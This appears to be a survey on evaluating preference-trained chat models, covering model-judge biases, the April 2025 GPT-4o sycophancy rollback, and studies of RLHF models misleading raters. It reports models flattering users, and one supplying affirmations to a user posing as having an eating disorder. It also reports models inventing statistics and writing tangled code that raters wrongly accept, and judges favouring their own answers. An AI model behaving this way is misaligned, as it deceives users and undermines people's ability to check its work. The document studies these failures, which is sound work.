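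To find out what influenced the judges, the researchers asked four of them to score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as give an overall verdict. Across models, style correlated with the verdict at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. These correlations are hard to interpret because a judge that picked a winner first and then chose style scores to match would produce the same pattern.

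Editing the answers gave better evidence. The researchers made one kind of change to all the answers from the Magpie model after DPO, then had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of judge score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes are not equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the false fact may affect only one sentence. It is harder to explain in this way why the shortened answers lost almost five times as much as the false ones, because the instructions for shortening said to keep every factual claim.

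Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's. LiveBench and HELM are collections of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena's ranking correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench's and 0.68 with HELM's. Eight models are too few for firm conclusions, because the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9.

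### Formatting, and which corrections worked

Judges released since then still have some of these biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, the same content appeared in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or padded answer, minus the share in which it chose the other answer.

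| Judge | Markdown over prose | Padded over original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might be easier to read, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The gap is wide, even though two readers is a small sample. The judges' length biases differed in direction as well as size, so a correction that suits one judge may be wrong for another. When the shorter answer had been truncated and left out real content, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

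Soumik then compared ways of improving the judges. With "swap", the judge compares the answers twice, in opposite orders, and differing verdicts count as a tie. With "reasoning", the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before giving a verdict. "Combined" uses both methods and adds a scoring guide. The table shows the percentage agreement with human labels on 400 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing.

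| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
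| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |

On MT-Bench, three improvements remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons: the combined method for Claude and Flash, and reasoning for Claude. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers, the usual precaution, lowered agreement with the labels for every judge. This is because the method records a tie when a judge's choice changes with the order, and a tie is always an error on LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer. Asking once in such cases is right about half the time. MT-Bench labels include ties, so a tie can be correct there.

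Asking judges to reason first never lowered their agreement with people on either benchmark, although only Claude's gains were statistically significant. It also reduced Claude's markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49. The combined method gave Claude its highest agreement on MT-Bench but raised its markdown bias to 0.73. Because a method can improve agreement with people while worsening a particular bias, developers have to measure both. No method reduced the preference for padding in every judge.

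A developer can control for formatting without changing the judge. Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging, and Dubois and colleagues suggest adding features such as lists to the length-control regression. The objection about useful length applies to both methods, because a table sometimes makes an answer easier to use.

### Separating self-preference from quality

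A judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased or may write better answers. In a small experiment, Dubois and colleagues had three models compare the same AlpacaEval answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, almost 13 points higher than the 32.7% it got from GPT-4 Turbo. But Mistral also gave the other three models win rates about 7 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only the remaining 6 points suggest self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

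*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of adjustment on a large scale. Twelve models that process both images and text each wrote captions for 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread, then did the same for the scores each writer received. The resulting scores measure how much higher a judge rates a writer than the other judges do. All twelve models rated their own captions above average on this measure.

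Some models also favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5 gave higher scores to captions from other models in the LLaVA family, possibly because they share components and training data. Using a different model as the judge may therefore not be enough if it comes from the same family as the model being judged. Combining several judges reduced the bias without lowering agreement with human ratings. These results concern one-sentence captions, so the size of the effect may differ for chat answers.

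Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, held quality constant instead. They worked as follows:

1. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote no answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
3. Each of the twenty models compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times.
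4. The same model compared pairs of equally good answers by others, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. Let ρ₀ be the share in which it chose the target both times.
5. The self-preference score is ρ − ρ₀.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, and usually chose the other model's answer. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Even among the 13 models that could reliably pick the better of two clearly unequal answers, only three had a bias close to zero.

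Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can't remove them completely. Each answer in a pair serves as the target once in the definition of ρ₀, so a consistent choice counts exactly half the time. This makes ρ₀ about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that always picks the answer with more formatting, and itself uses more formatting than any other model, would have a ρ of 1, a ρ₀ of 0.5 and a self-preference score of 0.5, even though it doesn't favor answers for being its own. The scores therefore measure self-preference and general preferences together. The distinction matters little when grading a preference-trained model, because either one would distort the win rate.

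Two other model judges determined which answers counted as equal in quality, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, most of which were deliberately chosen to be close.

The researchers reduced the bias by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, with more than half of the reduction coming from LongCat. Asking judges to reason first had reduced markdown bias, but it sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

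### Agreement with people

Despite these biases, the best model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Yang and colleagues cite figures from the original MT-Bench study, in which people agreed with each other on 81% to 82% of comparisons and with GPT-4 on 80% to 85%. Soumik found lower agreement on MT-Bench, probably in part because he counted ties as a third possible verdict. Model judges are also far cheaper than human raters. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to score 2,000 answers with a model and estimate that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

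An agreement rate counts all errors equally, but a win rate changes much more when the errors mostly favour one model. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, and a judge disagrees with them on 20% of the comparisons. If its errors favour each model equally, each still wins 50% of the time. If they all favour the model with longer answers, that model wins 70%. As with overlap scores, adding more prompts does not remove this bias. A developer with some human labels can detect and adjust for it, as *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes for position, length and family bias.

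Repeating the judgment cannot replace those labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
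| Average score above people's | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The human scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the low correlations. Scoring the same answer repeatedly measures only the randomness in a judge's output, and a model that always picks its most likely next token will repeat a wrong score exactly. A strong judge can repeat its errors just as consistently. The judges tested here are much weaker than the ones behind most published win rates, and all the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the correlations are little guide to how well a strong judge would do.

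## Human approval against correctness: the April 2025 GPT-4o update and two controlled studies

People sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or don't help them, yet evaluators usually treat people as right when a model judge disagrees with them. Preference training also rewards a model for approval, whether or not the answer is correct or helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

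### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out the update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users when an independent judgment would have served them better. It praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

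OpenAI trains each update by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The changes in the April update included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

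A simple calculation shows how changes that look harmless one at a time could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.6\,w = 0.2 - 0.8\,w$$

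The honest answer's lead disappears at w = 0.25. A change that sets w to 0.15 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.08. Two such changes raise w to 0.30 and put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI did not publish its real weights or say what the primary signal measures.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices between two answers, and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new model.

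Some of OpenAI's own expert testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It had to weigh good quantitative results against a few subjective warnings, and it released the model because the users who tried it had responded well.

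The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. OpenAI was therefore grading the model partly with the kind of signal it had used in training, a problem that Pombal and colleagues, in their work on translation, call metric interference. Here the metric was people's immediate reaction, which could not show whether the answers were good for them.

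By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What outsiders could check

People outside OpenAI could test the model's answers themselves. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. According to MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick collected other examples and details of a system prompt change that may have caused the behaviour.

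OpenAI instead attributes the problem to training. Both explanations can be true, because a prompt can strengthen or restrain a tendency the model acquired in training, and OpenAI reports that its emergency change to the system prompt removed much of the harm. Nobody outside the company could separate the effects of the prompt from those of training.

Outsiders also had no access to the reward signals or the test results, and OpenAI published no figures for either. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin", but welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Even in the second account, OpenAI was tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it described user feedback as "likely" to have amplified the shift. The public examples are good evidence that the model flattered people, but only OpenAI's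 account supports the claim that thumbs ratings contributed.

Among other fixes, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account of the update, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice. A sycophancy test is a stronger safeguard because it can penalize an answer that users like.

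### Raters with three minutes and known answers

The GPT-4o update had no published measure of correctness, and outsiders had no unmodified control to study. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argue for the choice | Write a Python program that solves a problem |
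| Counts as correct | The choice matches that of three to five readers who had no time limit | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B, after imitation training | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, after imitation training |
| Raters | 35 experienced native English readers | 10 students with Python experience |
| Time per output | 3 minutes, with the passage available | 10 minutes, with the option to run the program and write tests |

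The researchers trained the models with PPO against three rewards. Two came from reward models for question answering, one trained on human ratings of answers and arguments for this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The programming reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness and 0.63 between raters.

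The main study used 250 problems per task. Raters stated their confidence that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They did not know which model had written the output, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
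| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved under any of the three rewards. The last column shows the raters' false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both models got wrong, so a change in accuracy cannot explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, raters judged more than half of these wrong answers to be correct.

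Most raters made more errors on the trained model (between 71% and 90%, depending on the reward), even though they tried at least as hard. On the passages they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained version was also less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument.

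The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, which made errors harder to find by reading. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and raters noticed that it was missing a condition because the code was clearly organised. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but a rater who could not follow the code wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all three.

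### How far the time limits and rewards restrict the result

The study isolates the effect of training better than the GPT-4o update does, because the starting model and the problems stay the same. But it measures what hurried raters approve of. Raters had three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could check only part of it. With more time, they might have caught more of the invented evidence. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, though they point out that much of the feedback used to train and rank models comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on an answer.

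The three rewards are also different kinds of training signal. Only the general reward model learned from comparisons between answers, as in standard preference training. The programming reward contained no human judgments. It simulated the raters' reliance on easy tests, and the model learned to exploit that weakness.

As a check, the researchers trained the models with correctness as the reward. Correctness then rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. The earlier result therefore depended on a reward that could not distinguish right answers from plausible ones, not on reinforcement learning alone. A later examination of the code showed that the question-answering rewards were based on little information.

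### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment, but their retrained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, always A or always B. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to two features of the code that the original paper does not mention.

First, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left too little information to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so the model usually had to guess. Second, neither reward model saw the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

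Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They needed a language model that could process longer texts, so they used the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the language model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

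To find out how much the passage mattered, the team removed it again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must have prevented the fall. They lacked the computing budget to find out which.

The original researchers defend leaving out the passage as a way to simulate people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues reply that the human judges in the earlier study, on which this setup was modelled, had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The simulation also seems too restrictive for this study, because its raters could consult the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it.

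The replication does not refute the human results, since Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and did not retrain the models for the other two rewards. A more accurate model could still make more convincing mistakes. Suppose that, with the full passage, training raised the false-positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, and accuracy from 49% to 72%. Users would then accept fewer errors overall, with wrong but accepted answers falling from about 24% to 20% of all answers, although each error would be harder to spot.

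The programming experiment has similar but milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Nobody has repeated the experiment with longer limits.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Training against a reward that cannot check correctness can make wrong answers more convincing, but the study does not show how often ordinary preference training does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They consider such feedback different in important ways from the judgments of hired annotators.

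### Programmers working with seven models

Wen's raters judged finished answers but did not have to use them. Someone using a model for work can correct a flawed answer or lose time on one that looked promising. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, measured how a model's answers affect people's work. They gave 243 programmers, 80% of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. A task counted as complete when the program passed hidden tests.

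A control group of 39 programmers worked without a model, and the others each used one of seven models. Three models offered autocomplete suggestions in the code editor, and four answered questions in a chat window. The models had no access to the task unless the programmer described it, because real assistants also have to infer what a user wants.

To measure approval during the work, the researchers recorded the share of autocomplete suggestions that programmers accepted and the share of chat replies they copied code from. Afterwards, the programmers rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The times and ratings in the table combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model.

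| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved time but CodeLlama-7b did not, even though people accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions less often and rated it lower. A developer choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time.

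Programmers' comments suggest why. Of those who used CodeLlama-34b for autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, which several people found annoying even though it did not noticeably slow their work. These programmers disliked some faults that had little effect on their work, whereas Wen's raters had missed important ones.

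Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance, but the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 was best on every measure in the table, so preference and performance disagree only on the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference between their acceptance rates could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could the differences in copying. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time (78 seconds), though among chat users alone, those with CodeLlama-34b were 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

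GPT-4o's users gave it the highest rating, 6.9, but were no faster than users of GPT-3.5's chat version. The researchers added GPT-4o to the study after its release, so they could not randomly assign programmers to it along with the other models.

Another measure of approval matched performance more closely. The researchers checked whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. People kept suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. People often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so keeping a suggestion may be a better sign of its value than accepting it.

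The effect of assistance also varied by task type. It cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but increased the time for algorithmic problems by 11.4%. A single helpfulness rating at the end of a session cannot separate work that the assistant sped up from work that it slowed down.

### Which study measured what

| | Changed preference training | Measured correctness | Measured users' work |
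|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, together with other changes | In offline tests, with no published results | No, only ratings, choices and usage |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, starting from the same model, though one reward used no human judgments | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues | No, the models differed in size and origin | Yes, for the finished programs | Yes |

RealHumanEval cannot show how preference training affects a programmer's productivity. Its closest comparison is between autocomplete and chat versions of the same model family, which differ in interface as well as training. People rated chat as more helpful, although they performed similarly with both. The other two cases changed the training but did not follow users to the end of a task, so none of the three measured how preference training affects both what people approve of and what they achieve.

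### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two more recent experiments that directly varied how agreeable a model was when responding to personal conflicts. In one, people read a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants took the narrator's side and saw an AI answer that either affirmed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with Reddit. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a non-affirming model. The table shows how the affirming version changed participants' responses.

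| | Conflict of someone else | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers trained on such ratings, they would reward answers that made people less willing to apologise. However, the second experiment had no independent verdict on who was right, and the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the affirming answers may have been fair. The study also recorded what people intended to do but did not check whether they did it.

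Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a measure of finished work. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: a baseline, and three with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They tested each persona's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one persona and rated it on five-point scales, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

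| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Without pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions affected whether the model kept its answers under pressure rather than its underlying knowledge. People gave the most accurate persona the lowest ratings. They rated neither sycophantic persona above the baseline, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with users' stated views at least 70% of the time.

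The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in this study knowingly preferred a false answer. The objective persona may also have seemed colder, because the instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The emails did not differ reliably in quality, but they were so simple that good feedback could do little to improve them, and a model graded them. Naveed and Fain cite a study by Bo and colleagues, which used a harder technical task and found that a sycophantic assistant kept novices from correcting their misconceptions.

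There is also evidence that people respond less well to obvious flattery than to moderate support. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic" answers. In most conditions, warmth ratings peaked for affirmative answers, which supported the user but kept some balance, and fell for sycophantic ones. This is compatible with the results from Cheng and colleagues, who compared only two versions and so could show that people prefer support to criticism, but not whether they would like even more support.

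In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants distrusted an agent that both complimented them and adopted their opinions, and one compared it to a "yes man". Others took an agent's agreement as real support for their ideas, especially when its tone was neutral. A developer who tests only for praise could therefore miss the sycophancy that users are least likely to notice.

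## How to evaluate one preference-trained model: a worked plan

None of the three studies of approval changed only the preference training and then followed people to the end of a task. Developers could do this, since they usually have both the preference-trained model and the supervised baseline it started from. Suppose a team has both versions of a chat model for everyday questions and wants to know whether preference training made the answers more helpful. The plan below starts with the checks that need the fewest resources and ends with the one that needs the most, a trial with users.

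### The same unseen prompts for both models

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature. In the Reddit experiment, changing only the temperature reversed the ROUGE ranking. The prompts must not appear in the preference data or in the set the team used to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

Giving both models the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose the baseline answers 700 of 1,000 factual questions correctly and the new model 730. If each model had answered its own 1,000 questions, the difference would be 3 points plus or minus 4.0, which could be chance. Now suppose both answered the same 1,000 questions, and the new model alone was right on 70 and the baseline alone on 40. The variance of the difference per question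 is 0.11 − 0.03² = 0.109, and the result is 3 points plus or minus 2.0. Separate question sets would need to be almost four times as large to give the same precision.

The team should decide how to count failures before seeing any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would have evaluators state how they classify refusals, partial answers and malformed outputs. The choice matters because training can change how often a model declines to answer, as it did in the persona benchmark.

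The baseline comparison measures the effect of the whole preference-training stage, including its data. To find out whether training on comparisons between answers helped more than training on better examples alone, the team would need a third model, trained only to imitate the preferred answers.

### How many comparisons

If the two models are equally good, the new one should win half of its comparisons. To detect a true win rate of p, the team needs about

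$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is (0.98 + 0.418)² = 1.95 and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
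| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

These comparisons must be independent. Three labels on one pair of answers carry less information than one label on each of three pairs, because the labellers are reacting to the same answers. If labels on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, the team would need 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 times as many labels, or about 1,400 labels on 470 prompts. Near-identical prompts cause the same problem.

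Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared answers. The researchers took 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of different strengths and 10.4 minutes when both came from one model. Comparing two versions of one model is closer to the second case, so careful labels for 780 comparisons would take about 135 hours, which is the main reason to use a model judge.

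### Blinding and order

Neither the labellers nor the judge should know which model wrote an answer, and the answers should appear in random order. Blinding is never complete, because preference training leaves recognisable habits such as opening with "Certainly!", but the team can at least remove model names and show all answers in the same layout.

The order of the answers affects strong judges too. When Feng and colleagues asked judges to compare each pair in both orders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs. Having a judge write its own scoring criteria first reduced this kind of inconsistency by 16.1%. People were inconsistent on up to a third of pairs, so the answers shown to them should be in random order as well.

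A judge can compare every pair in both orders, with each model getting half a point when the verdicts conflict. These ties lowered agreement in Soumik's tests on pairs with a clear winner. In a win rate, however, half a point is the average score from picking one order at random, so using both orders reduces noise without changing the expected result.

### Length and distance from the baseline

The team should report the average length of each model's answers, and an ordinary win rate beside a length-controlled one.

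The team should also report the KL divergence of the trained model from the baseline. To estimate it, the team samples answers from the trained model, computes the log probability of each answer under both models, subtracts the baseline's value from the trained model's, and averages the differences. The answers must come from the trained model because this divergence is defined as an average over that model's answers. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have a larger divergence even if each token changes equally, and the team should therefore report answer length next to the divergence.

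KL divergence helps the team compare versions saved during one training run and go back to an earlier one if over-optimisation has set in, but it doesn't measure quality.

### A score from outside the training

The reward model used to train the new version can't also grade it, and a second reward model trained on held-out comparisons may repeat its errors. A model judge is a better choice if it had no part in labelling the preference data and comes from a different family than the models under test. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages cited in AI answers, gives similar advice for that field and adds that evaluators should keep at least one measure that needs no judge.

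For a chat model, a measure that needs no judge could be the share of programs that pass their tests or the share of arithmetic questions answered correctly. Overlap scores need no judge either, but they are only as good as their references. If BLEU falls while the other scores rise, the team should read some answers before deciding which score to trust.

### Facts and expert rubrics

Preference labels can hide serious errors, so the team should check facts separately. A person can take a random sample of answers from each model, mark every claim that a user might act on, and look it up. The report should give both the number of false claims per answer and the share of claims that are false, because a longer answer can have a lower share and still contain more errors.

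When a good answer can take many forms, experts can write a rubric, a list of things that an answer to a particular prompt must contain or avoid. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 judges whether the last reply in the conversation meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

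As an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 8 | yes | yes |
| Asks how old the child is | 5 | no | no |
| Uses plain language | 2 | yes | yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −8 | no | yes |
| Score | | 10/15 = 67% | 2/15 = 13% |

A parent who doesn't know about the danger of aspirin might like both answers equally. The rubric gives them different scores because a physician decided in advance how much to penalize the error.

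A rubric misses anything its writers did not think of. Length still affects the score, because an answer that covers more ground has more chances to earn points. The judge can also misread an answer. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, which supports the grading but does not show that patients would do better. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for people who use model judges, suggests asking how the criteria were chosen and validated, what they leave out and whose values they reflect.

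It is also hard to bring the same experts back for a later round. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on executive decisions, warns that a new group would produce different numbers and that adding newer models later may mean repeating the whole study. The team should therefore have the same experts grade answers from both versions in one round, and keep some of those answers to mix into any later round.

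### Correcting a judge with 100 human labels

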